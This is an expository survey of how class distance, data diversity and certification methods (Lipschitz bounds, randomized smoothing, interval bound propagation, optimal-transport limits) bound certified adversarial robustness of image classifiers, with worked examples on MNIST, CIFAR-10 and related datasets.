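# How training data diversity and class similarity affect certifiable adversarial robustness

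## What a robustness certificate proves and which properties of the data matter

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It is certifiably robust at an input when a proof shows that no change to that input below a stated size can alter the prediction. An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberately chosen change so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the search for robustness proofs to two discoveries of 2013 and 2014. Biggio and colleagues evaded trained classifiers by altering the inputs, and Szegedy and colleagues found that deep image classifiers misclassify altered pictures that look unchanged to a person.

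Many early defences held against the attacks known at the time and then failed against stronger ones. A robustness certificate proves that no attack can change the classifier's prediction for a given input by altering that input within a set limit. But researchers can certify far fewer inputs than their classifiers get right. This gap may depend partly on how close the classes are to one another, how widely each class is spread across the input space, and how many varied examples the training set contains.

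A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to this list, and it is meaningful only once the way of measuring that change is specified. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels to one pixel, 25 levels to each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels to each of 1,000 pixels.

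Radii in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distance are not directly comparable. CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers each. Tests on it often use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which lets all 3,072 numbers change by up to 8 levels at once. The resulting ℓ2 change can be as large as 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, as common in the literature. That is about a twelfth as large.

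### Robust accuracy and its certified lower bound

Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within that radius. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for neural networks in general, so in practice the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Attacks give only an upper bound, because a different attack might succeed where one failed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten "eight". A standard gradient-based attack, run for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, found no error within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, but an exhaustive search within the same radius found a perturbed version that the network classified as a "two".

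A certificate is a proof, for one input, that the classifier's prediction stays the same within a stated radius of that input. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at that radius, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy on that test set. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, 55 of those 80 have certificates, and the best available attack breaks 15 of the 80. The robust accuracy is then between 55% and 65%. Stronger attacks can lower the upper bound and better proofs can raise the lower bound without any change to the classifier.

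A robustness certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. If a network confidently labels a cat as a dog, a certificate at that image guarantees that the network will also label every nearby image a dog. As Brau and colleagues observe, certifying correctness would require access to the true label at the moment of prediction, which no current method has. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions, which the tester can identify because the test set is labeled. A classifier that returns the same class for every input has a certificate of unlimited radius everywhere, but its certified robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%.

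### Three ways to compute a certificate

The first family of methods limits how steeply a network's output can change. A network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The Lipschitz constant L of the network is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs: a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε moves the list of scores by at most Lε. The score margin is the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. An attacker closes this gap fastest by lowering the leading score and raising the runner-up by equal amounts. If each moves by a, the score list has moved by a√2 and the gap has shrunk by 2a, so a perturbation of length ε can close at most √2·Lε of the margin. Hence the result that Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*: the prediction cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

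margin / (L√2).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the certified radius is 0.3/1.414, or 0.212, which exceeds the common test radius of 0.141. With L = 2, the same margin gives a radius of only 0.106, so the image does not count as certified at the test radius.

L is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers usually gives a value that is far too large, because successive layers seldom stretch the same direction most. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their computed bound exceeded the true constant by a factor of about 40 on a network trained in the ordinary way. A large margin does not ensure robustness if L is also large. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary ResNet-56, a common 56-layer image network, the margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built so that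 L is at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. Builders of such networks constrain every layer to a constant of at most 1 and then train for large margins. Computing the certificate takes a single pass through the network.

Randomized smoothing takes a different route and needs no knowledge of the network's interior. It starts from any base classifier, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, and returns the class that the base classifier chooses most often. The certificate concerns this majority vote and not the base classifier. If p1 is the probability of the most common class under the noise and p2 that of the runner-up, Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote is constant within the ℓ2 radius

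(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.25, p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.32.

The proof is simplest with two classes. Shifting the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. We know only that the base classifier assigned a share p1 of the original cloud to the winning class. Of all classifiers that do this, the one that loses the most votes under the shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share for the winning class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the shift. That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p1), which is again 0.32 in the example. Because the base classifier could have such a boundary, it is impossible to certify a larger radius from the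 vote shares alone.

Nobody can compute those shares exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, in which a first batch of noisy copies identifies the leading class and a second batch gives a lower bound on p1 at a chosen level of confidence. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p1 at 99.9% confidence is 0.9931, so with σ = 0.25 the radius cannot exceed about 0.62. Raising σ raises this limit, but the added noise also removes detail that distinguishes one class from another. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at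 σ = 1.

Smoothing is similar to the Lipschitz method because the noise limits how steeply the vote can change. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, each class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Dividing the gap between the two transformed probabilities by 2/σ gives exactly the smoothing radius.

Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer to compute an outer bound on the network's possible outputs for inputs within the radius. In the simplest version, which Gowal and colleagues used for training, the bound is an interval for each number in the layer. A linear layer with weight matrix W and offset b maps intervals with centres μ and half-widths r to intervals with centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on the two ends of each interval separately.

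Suppose a network with inputs x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4 has one layer, which computes h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, followed by a ReLU. The score of class A is h1 and the score of class B is h2. Without a perturbation, the scores are 1.0 and 0.2, so the network predicts A. The intervals for two ℓ∞ radii are as follows.

| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| x2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
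| h1 (score of A) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| h2 before the ReLU | 0.0 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| h2 after the ReLU (score of B) | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Lowest A minus highest B | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| True smallest gap between A and B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

At ε = 0.1, the lowest possible score of A exceeds the highest possible score of B, so the network is certified. At ε = 0.3, the intervals overlap and the method returns no certificate, although the network is still robust. A's score is lowest when x1 is as small as possible, and B's is highest when x1 is as large as possible. No single input meets both conditions, but the intervals don't capture this. The resulting imprecision accumulates over many layers. Gowal and colleagues found that training a network directly against its interval bounds makes the bounds much tighter, because training then fits the network to the certification method.

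Exact methods avoid this looseness by searching all cases, but they require so much computation that they have been confined to networks of moderate size. All of these guarantees are theorems about real numbers, while certifiers run on rounded arithmetic. Brau and colleagues report a study by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one Lipschitz-based certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius of 1.58, even though there were adversarial examples within that radius. A common source of such errors is a numerical routine that approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. If the routine stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large.

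### Three causes of failure

When a test image has no certificate, the explanation may lie in the task, in the training or in the proof. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, drew up a list of possible reasons for the vulnerability of classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet hit on the right algorithm. All but the first describe a robust classifier that exists and that training does not find. Certification adds a further way to fail, since a network can be robust without anyone being able to prove it. This leaves three causes:

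1. No robust classifier exists for the task at the chosen radius.
2. A robust classifier exists, but training cannot find it from the available examples.
3. Training has found a robust classifier, but the method cannot certify it.

These causes of failure call for different remedies. If photographs of two classes lie within 2ε of each other, some input lies within ε of both, and no classifier can give it both labels, so neither more training data nor a tighter proof will help. If training is at fault, more or better examples may help. Prach and Lampert prove that for some tasks a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet no algorithm given the available examples does much better than chance under attack. In the example of the small layer at ε = 0.3, the failure comes only from a loose bound, and a tighter one would fix it.

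Whether a robust classifier exists also depends on which classifiers are allowed. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks on which every simple classifier fails under ℓ∞ perturbations but a more complex one is robust. Certification methods often restrict the kind of network one can use. For example, a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 cannot represent every function that an unconstrained network can. A claim that no robust classifier exists is therefore weaker if it covers only networks of one design than if it covers every function from inputs to labels.

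Two comparisons help identify the cause of low certified accuracy. If a network can be certified on nearly all of its training images but on a much smaller share of its test images, it is flexible enough to fit the training data robustly and the certification method works on it, so the likely problem is generalizing from a limited sample. A large gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under strong attacks suggests that the certification method is the problem, though attacks that are too weak would produce the same gap.

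Each result about the data bears on one of these causes. Measurements of the distance and overlap between classes concern whether a robust classifier exists, as does the isoperimetric argument that even a small set of misclassified inputs in high dimension lies close to almost every input. Theorems on sample size and experiments with added training images concern whether a robust classifier can be learned. Evidence on what a given method can prove about an already robust network concerns certification.

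### What "similar classes" and "diverse data" can mean

Researchers call two classes "similar" in at least four senses. In the simplest sense, two classes are similar if some example of one is close to some example of the other in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines classes as r-separated if every pair of examples with different labels is at least 2r apart. This separation directly determines how large a perturbation a classifier can tolerate.

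Overlap between distributions depends on probability rather than distance. Two classes overlap if the same input can belong to either. Even the best possible classifier then makes some errors, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) uses it to derive an upper limit on certified robust accuracy. Classes can be very close together and still overlap little or not at all. For example, two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres 6 apart have no gap between them, since each extends without limit, yet the best classifier errs on only 0.13% of inputs. Two thin, parallel sheets of points 0.01 apart don't overlap anywhere, but no classifier can be robust on both sheets at a radius of 0.01.

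Classes can also be close together or far apart in a network's learned features, the internal representation it computes before it assigns scores. *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), describes several training methods that push classes apart in this representation, including one by Mustafa and colleagues, who blamed adversarial vulnerability on the closeness of classes there. Separation between features depends on the network as much as on the data, and training can change it. By itself, it proves little about robustness, because an unconstrained network can place two almost identical images far apart in its features by stretching the space between them, and that stretching makes the network fragile. If the Lipschitz constant of the feature layers is L, features can be at most L times as far apart as the inputs.

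Classes can also be similar in the sense that people mix them up or annotators disagree about a label. This human confusion need not follow pixel distance. Two photographs of the same dog against different backgrounds can differ in most of their pixels, while a cat and a dog on the same sofa may differ in few. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses the term misalignment for the resulting pattern, in which an example lies nearer to an example of another class than to its own class. Misalignment can occur even in data whose classes are well separated. Yang and colleagues grant that some dogs may look like cats, but note that standard image collections are quite clean and mostly leave such pictures out. A finding that classes in these collections are far apart in pixels may therefore not carry over to the harder images that a deployed system receives.

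"Diverse data" also has several meanings. Spread is how widely a distribution extends through input space, compared with the perturbation radius. Coverage is how much of the distribution lies near some training example, and it is the sense of diversity that matters for learning. A third sense is the number of distinct examples. Having more of them usually raises coverage, but ten thousand near-copies of one photograph cover little more than the original does. A fourth is the number of domains, or kinds of source, such as photographs, drawings and medical scans.

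The position of training examples can matter more than their number. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) illustrates this with two groups of points in a plane, separated by a gap. Any line that passes between the groups classifies every point correctly, but if the required radius is as large as the gap permits, only one line is also robust. The learner can locate that line only from examples at the edges of the groups.

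These properties can conflict. When a class is spread widely relative to ε, a small region of errors can lie far from most inputs, which makes a robust classifier more likely to exist. But the same spread leaves a fixed number of training examples more thinly spaced. If a class doubles its extent in ten independent directions, all parallel to the boundary with its neighbour, the distance between the classes stays the same, but equally dense coverage takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many examples. Adding a new domain can help the training data cover more of the inputs the classifier will receive in use, but it can also add images that lie close to another class.

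Finer labels also have conflicting effects. Dividing the class "animal" into "cat" and "dog" puts a boundary between groups that may lie close together, so the smallest distance between classes either shrinks or stays the same. Yet Xiong and colleagues report evidence that finer labels may improve robustness by letting a network learn more compact features for very similar images. The survey also found that most studies examine a single property of the data, although it is hard to change one without changing others. For instance, reducing the number of input dimensions tends to help learning but leaves fewer features for telling the classes apart.

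## How the distance between classes limits every classifier

If two inputs of different classes lie at most 2ε apart, every classifier fails under attack on at least one of them, because an attacker can move either input to their midpoint, where both get the same label. The minimum number of errors on a dataset depends on how many such pairs can be formed without using any input twice, because each of these pairs forces a separate error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses optimal transport to turn this count into an exact formula for the least possible robust error. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching one distribution to another so that a chosen total, such as the distance moved, is as small as possible.

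### From one close pair to a whole distribution

Assume that the two classes are equally common. A pairing matches the inputs of class A with those of class B and uses up all the probability of each class exactly once, if necessary by splitting one input's probability among several partners. In any pairing, some share of the pairs lies more than 2ε apart. Let D be the smallest such share over all possible pairings. The theorem states that

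least robust error = (1 − D)/2.

Half of the theorem follows from the midpoint argument. In the best pairing, a fraction 1 − D of the pairs have members within 2ε of each other, and any classifier makes an error on at least one member of each such pair. Since every pair has two members, the error over all inputs is at least (1 − D)/2.

The other half is that some classifier achieves this error. For a finite set of inputs, we draw a line between every two inputs of different classes that lie within 2ε of each other. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the largest number of lines that share no endpoint equals the smallest number of inputs that touch every line. If we set aside that smallest group of inputs, any two remaining inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart. The regions within ε of them therefore do not overlap, and a classifier can give each region the class of its input. It fails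 only on the inputs set aside.

For example, suppose class A consists of the points 0, 3 and 10 on a line, class B consists of the points 1, 6 and 14, and each point has probability 1/6.

| ε | Pairs within 2ε (A with B) | Largest set of such pairs that share no point | Least robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 with 1, 3 with 1 | 0 with 1 | 1/6 |
| 1.5 | the same, and 3 with 6 | 0 with 1, 3 with 6 | 2/6 |
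| 2 | the same, and 10 with 6, 10 with 14 | 0 with 1, 3 with 6, 10 with 14 | 3/6 |

At ε = 1, two of the three pairs in the best pairing are more than 2 apart, so D = 2/3 and the formula gives an error of 1/6. A classifier that returns A below 4.5, B from 4.5 to 8, A from 8 to 12 and B above 12 achieves this error, because it fails only at the point 1. That point conflicts with two points of class A, but a classifier that fails there can still be correct at both of them under attack. At ε = 2, no classifier does better under attack than one that always returns the same class.

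The result at ε = 1.5 depends on letting the attacker use the full radius, as Bhagoji and colleagues assume. The points 3 and 6 are exactly 2ε apart, so if every perturbation had to be strictly smaller than ε, they would not conflict and the least error would still be 1/6.

The formula also connects the distance between classes with their overlap. At ε = 0, two inputs conflict only if they are identical, so (1 − D)/2 is the Bayes error. Raising ε adds conflicts between inputs that are close but not identical. If the classifier must come from a restricted family, such as networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the formula still gives a lower bound on its error, but even the best classifier in the family may have a higher error than this bound.

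### Two bell curves

Bhagoji and colleagues also worked out the least robust error for classes with Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distributions. Take two equally common classes with standard deviation σ in every direction. Their centres lie on opposite sides of a midpoint, each at ℓ2 distance m from it, and the attacker has an ℓ2 radius ε no larger than m. The least robust error is

Φ(−(m − ε)/σ),

with Φ as in the formula for randomized smoothing.

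A flat boundary halfway between the centres achieves this error. Only the coordinate along the line through the centres affects the prediction. For an input from the right-hand class, this coordinate equals m + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and the attacker can lower it by ε. The attack succeeds if m + σZ − ε falls below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−(m − ε)/σ). By symmetry, the probability is the same for the left-hand class.

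No classifier can do better, because an attacker can move every input by ε straight toward the other class. This leaves two bell curves of unchanged width whose centres are only m − ε from the midpoint. Even the best classifier then misclassifies inputs with probability Φ(−(m − ε)/σ), and a better attack could only raise this error.

With σ = ε = 1, an attack raises the error from 0.1% to 2.3% when m = 3, and from 6.7% to 30.9% when m = 1.5. The attacker moves each centre the same distance toward the midpoint in both cases, but that distance is a third of the way when m = 3 and two thirds when m = 1.5.

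In this example, the same boundary is best with and without an attacker. The best boundary can change under ℓ∞ attacks, which can shift every coordinate by up to ε at once. Such an attack can remove the difference between the classes in any coordinate where their centres are within ε of the midpoint. Suppose σ = 1, ε = 0.1, and the centres are 2 from the midpoint in one strong coordinate and 0.1 from it in each of 400 weak coordinates. The formula of Bhagoji and colleagues then gives these errors for two classifiers.

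| Classifier | Error without an attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights all 401 coordinates in proportion to the distance of the centres | 0.2% | 9.0% |
| Uses only the strong coordinate | 2.3% | 2.9% |

The classifier that uses all the coordinates has the lowest possible error without an attack, and the one that uses a single coordinate has the lowest possible robust error. No classifier has both, because the weak coordinates together carry a lot of information about the class, all of which the attacker can remove.

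### Unequal and more numerous classes

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) showed that a similar trade-off arises for ℓ2 attacks when one class is more common than the other. If the right-hand class makes up 90% of the inputs, with m = 1.5 and σ = ε = 1, the most accurate boundary lies 0.73 to the left of the midpoint. The boundary with the least robust error lies 2.20 to the left, beyond the centre of the rare class. Moving the boundary there protects the common class, largely at the expense of the rare one. The share of rare inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack rises from 22% to 76%.

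With three classes, the most robust classifier may never predict one of them. In an example by Dobriban and colleagues, three bell curves lie in a row, with 30% of the inputs in the middle class and 35% in each outer class. The neighbouring centres are 3 apart, and σ = ε = 1. A classifier that predicts all three classes can have an ordinary error of about 9%, but its robust error is at least 40%. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has an ordinary error of 30% and a robust error of 32%. They found that a very small change in the parameters can switch the most robust classifier from one form to the other, which never happens with only two classes.

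Conflicts are also harder to count when there are more than two classes. Suppose three equally common examples, each from a different class, lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length s. In ℓ2 distance, each pair conflicts if s is at most 2ε, but a single input can be within ε of all three only if s is at most √3·ε, or about 1.73ε. Between these two values, the examples conflict in pairs but not all at once, and a list of conflicting pairs can't be used to tell this case from one where all three conflict at once.

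In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) handle such cases with a linear program. They give each example a variable between 0 and 1, the probability that the classifier classifies it correctly under attack. Whenever an attacker can turn a set of examples from different classes into the same input, their probabilities can add up to at most 1. The highest weighted average of these probabilities that meets all the constraints is the best possible robust accuracy.

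When the three examples in the triangle conflict only in pairs, the best robust accuracy is 50%, which a classifier achieves by tossing a fair coin between the two possible classes wherever two regions overlap. If all three regions share a point, the best robust accuracy is 33%. A deterministic classifier gets only 33% in both cases because it can protect just one of the three examples. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that with two classes, a deterministic classifier can achieve the lowest possible error, so randomizing never helps. For ℓ∞ attacks, examples that all conflict in pairs also conflict jointly, because the regions within ε are boxes aligned with the axes, and if every two such boxes overlap, all of them share a point.

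The linear program soon becomes too large to solve. With ten classes of 5,000 training images each, as in CIFAR-10, there are about 10³⁷ sets of images that might conflict. Dai and colleagues therefore consider only small sets, which gives a lower bound on the least error. This bound nearly matches a separate upper bound at the radii used in practice. Combining the least errors for each pair of classes gives a much looser bound. They found that trained networks fall much further short of the optimum on many classes than on two.

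García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) extend pairing directly in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*. They match as many distributions at once as there are classes, and recover both the best robust classifier and the best attack from the solution.

### How far the most robust boundary moves

The bell curves show that the most accurate boundary may or may not be the most robust one. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on how far apart these boundaries can be for two classes. They measure the greatest distance, within a bounded part of the input space, from a point in the region one classifier assigns to a class to the region the other classifier assigns to the same class. This distance is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate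 boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it may have corners.

The boundary can move less than these upper limits allow. When two equally common classes follow bell curves of equal width, the boundary does not move at all under ℓ2 attack. If one class instead makes up 90% of the inputs, with m = 1.5 and σ = 1, the boundary moves by about 0.49ε for small ε, which is consistent with the limit for smooth boundaries.

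The boundary moves because every stretch of it exposes the inputs within ε on either side, so a shorter boundary exposes fewer inputs, even if it misclassifies some. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a class whose region has a sharp corner. Rounding off the corner to a depth r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which prevents errors in proportion to εr. It also misclassifies an area proportional to r². The two classes are almost equally likely near the boundary, so the average added error per unit of that area is proportional to r, and the total added error is proportional to r³. The prevented and added errors balance when r is proportional to √ε. For a disc-shaped region, a similar calculation gives a shift proportional to ε. Both calculations are heuristic and compare only one family of boundaries, but they suggest that the two rates cannot be improved.

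An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, and at ε = 0.01 that factor is 0.9985, so the bound is almost uninformative. The new factor, √ε, is 0.1 at the same ε in any dimension, although the constant in front of it can still grow with d.

The theorem applies to classes that meet. It assumes that inputs can occur anywhere and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other on each side of the boundary. If an empty gap separates the classes, many boundaries are equally accurate, so there is no single best boundary from which to measure a shift. A version for finite samples requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with d, so it is of little use for images.

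### Distances in image collections

Whether robustness must reduce accuracy on images therefore depends on whether there is a gap between image classes. Yang and colleagues searched each of four collections for the two images with different labels that are closest in ℓ∞ distance. Among these collections, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains pictures from some of the ImageNet classes. The last column divides the smallest distance between training images with different labels by the usual perturbation radius.

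| Collection | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Ratio to ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

Yang and colleagues summarize these distances as 3 to 7 times the usual radius, which fits every dataset except Restricted ImageNet. The ratio must exceed 2 to rule out a conflict, and SVHN clears that threshold by much less than the others. Some MNIST experiments use a radius of 0.3, which lowers the ratio to about 2.5.

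The SVHN figure leaves out three of its 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Two copies of a picture are at distance zero, so a single labelling mistake can reduce the minimum distance between classes to zero. The transport formula is far less sensitive, because one conflicting pair among 73,257 images forces only one error, or about 0.001%.

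Yang and colleagues also proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier with perfect accuracy and robustness at radius r. It assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member. A perturbation of length up to r leaves an input within r of its own class and at least r from every other class. The classifier's scores are distances divided by r, so each has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, and on unperturbed inputs the correct class leads by at least 2. These two facts would be enough to certify the full radius, but the classifier must know every possible member of each class, which a finite training set does not provide. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall of trained networks to training methods that either let the network's outputs change too quickly near the data or generalize poorly to new images.

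Bhagoji and colleagues applied their formula to two classes at a time. They took 2,000 training images from each of the classes numbered 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. For each radius, they found the largest set of conflicting pairs that share no image. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the least error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero below a radius of 0.5. At 0.5, it jumps to one half because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, the least error stayed at zero up to a radius of about 0.2, while the defences of the time had shown robustness only up to 0.1.

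For ℓ2 attacks, robust training stopped converging at radii above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. But an attacker needs a much larger ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 classes are the furthest apart, so the distance between classes in the sample cannot explain why networks have the most trouble becoming robust on CIFAR-10.

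### Altering the images but not their meaning

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, examined the role of distance by changing the images themselves. They first point out that a reversible change to the inputs can completely alter the robust error, even though it leaves the Bayes error unchanged because a classifier can undo it.

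Their example is a cube of d dimensions filled evenly with inputs. If the class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half, an ℓ∞ attacker can flip only inputs within ε of the dividing plane, which make up a share of 2ε. If the inputs are rearranged so that the class depends on whether the average of all coordinates exceeds one half, the attacker can move that average by ε. This is a large change because in high dimension nearly all inputs have an average very close to one half. The most accurate classifier then has a robust error of at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the robust error rises from 6% to at least 92%. Always returning one class would be more robust, with an error of 50%. The classes touch in both arrangements, so the minimum distance between them is zero in each and cannot explain the difference in robust error.

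Ding and colleagues trained and tested networks on altered images. They softened the edges of the MNIST digits and pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images toward 0 or 1, which makes the colours harsher but leaves the objects recognizable. They used adversarial training, in which networks learn from attacked images, and tested the networks with a strong gradient-based attack. At an intermediate strength of the colour change, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Pushing pixel values toward the middle of the range instead lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%. Simply brightening or darkening the images also changed robust accuracy considerably.

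Rounding every pixel of the MNIST images to black or white also lowered the certified error. Using a certification method by Wong and Kolter, Ding and colleagues obtained a certified error of 3.00% on the rounded images and 37.70% on the originals. The rounded images are easier because any two different ones are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a classifier can exactly undo any perturbation of radius below 0.5 by rounding each pixel.

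Images that are harder to classify can be easier to classify robustly. On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training reached 92.7% accuracy and adversarial training reached 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues replaced each picture with a drawing of its edges, ordinary accuracy fell to 88.3% but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%. The drawings contain less information about the clothing, but their pixels are all black or white.

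Robust accuracy was higher on the altered collections whose classes were farther apart. To test whether distance alone explained this, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and the black-and-white MNIST images until their average distance between classes matched that of the softened images. The table gives the robustness they measured at each matched distance.

| Distance between classes | Softened MNIST | Original MNIST, reduced contrast | Black-and-white MNIST, reduced contrast |
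|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

The three results in each row differ, so distance alone does not determine robustness. Part of the explanation may be that the distance between classes and the size of the attacks were measured differently. The attacks were limited in ℓ∞ distance, but a value near 7 cannot be an ℓ∞ distance, which never exceeds 1 between these images. A black-and-white image at 80% contrast has pixels of only two values, 0.8 apart, so rounding can still undo a perturbation of 0.3. Softened edges have intermediate values, so the same perturbation can make them round either way.

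Ding and colleagues also tested whether images with extreme pixel values are safer because pixels cannot go below 0 or above 1, which leaves the attacker less room. When they let the attack exceed those limits, the differences in robustness remained. Xiong and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to measure class separation on a real dataset. The same datasets can rank differently depending on whether separation is measured by the distance to the nearest image of another class, the number of conflicting pairs or an average distance between classes.

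### What a minimum distance in a sample can show

The distance between the nearest two images from different classes in a sample is only an upper limit on the distance between the classes, because adding images can lower this minimum but never raise it. For example, two bell curves have no gap between them, but any finite sample from them will have one.

In high dimensions, the classes in a sample can be very far apart even when their labels are random. Suppose we generate 50,000 images of the size used in CIFAR-10, with every pixel value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and label each image A or B by a coin toss. The chance that any two of these images lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.9 is about 1 in 20,000. The two classes in the sample are therefore almost certainly more than 28 times the usual radius apart, much farther than the classes in CIFAR-10. The transport formula also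 gives a lowest possible robust error of zero on this sample. But because the labels are random, no classifier can get more than half of new images right on average, even without an attack.

Photographs are not random noise, and high ordinary accuracy on test images shows that their classes do not overlap heavily. But the example shows that a large minimum distance can result from thin sampling alone. A more informative test would compare each image's distance to the nearest image of another class with its distance to the nearest image of its own class. If the two distances are similar, the measured gap is weak evidence about the boundary between the classes.

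The lowest possible robust error tends to be too low when computed from a sample. A classifier can fit chance patterns in the sample, so the best error on the sample is on average no higher than the best error on the full distribution. A positive value is still a limit that no classifier can beat on those images.

Distances from test images to training images give somewhat stronger evidence, because the test images are new. None of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lies within 2ε of a training image with a different label. If the test images are a random sample of the same kind of pictures, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of new pictures would lie that close. Yang and colleagues reason similarly that close pairs, if they exist, are too rare to affect test results much. However, the 0.03% limit applies only to distances from the 50,000 training images, which are a tiny fraction of the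 pictures that could belong to each class.

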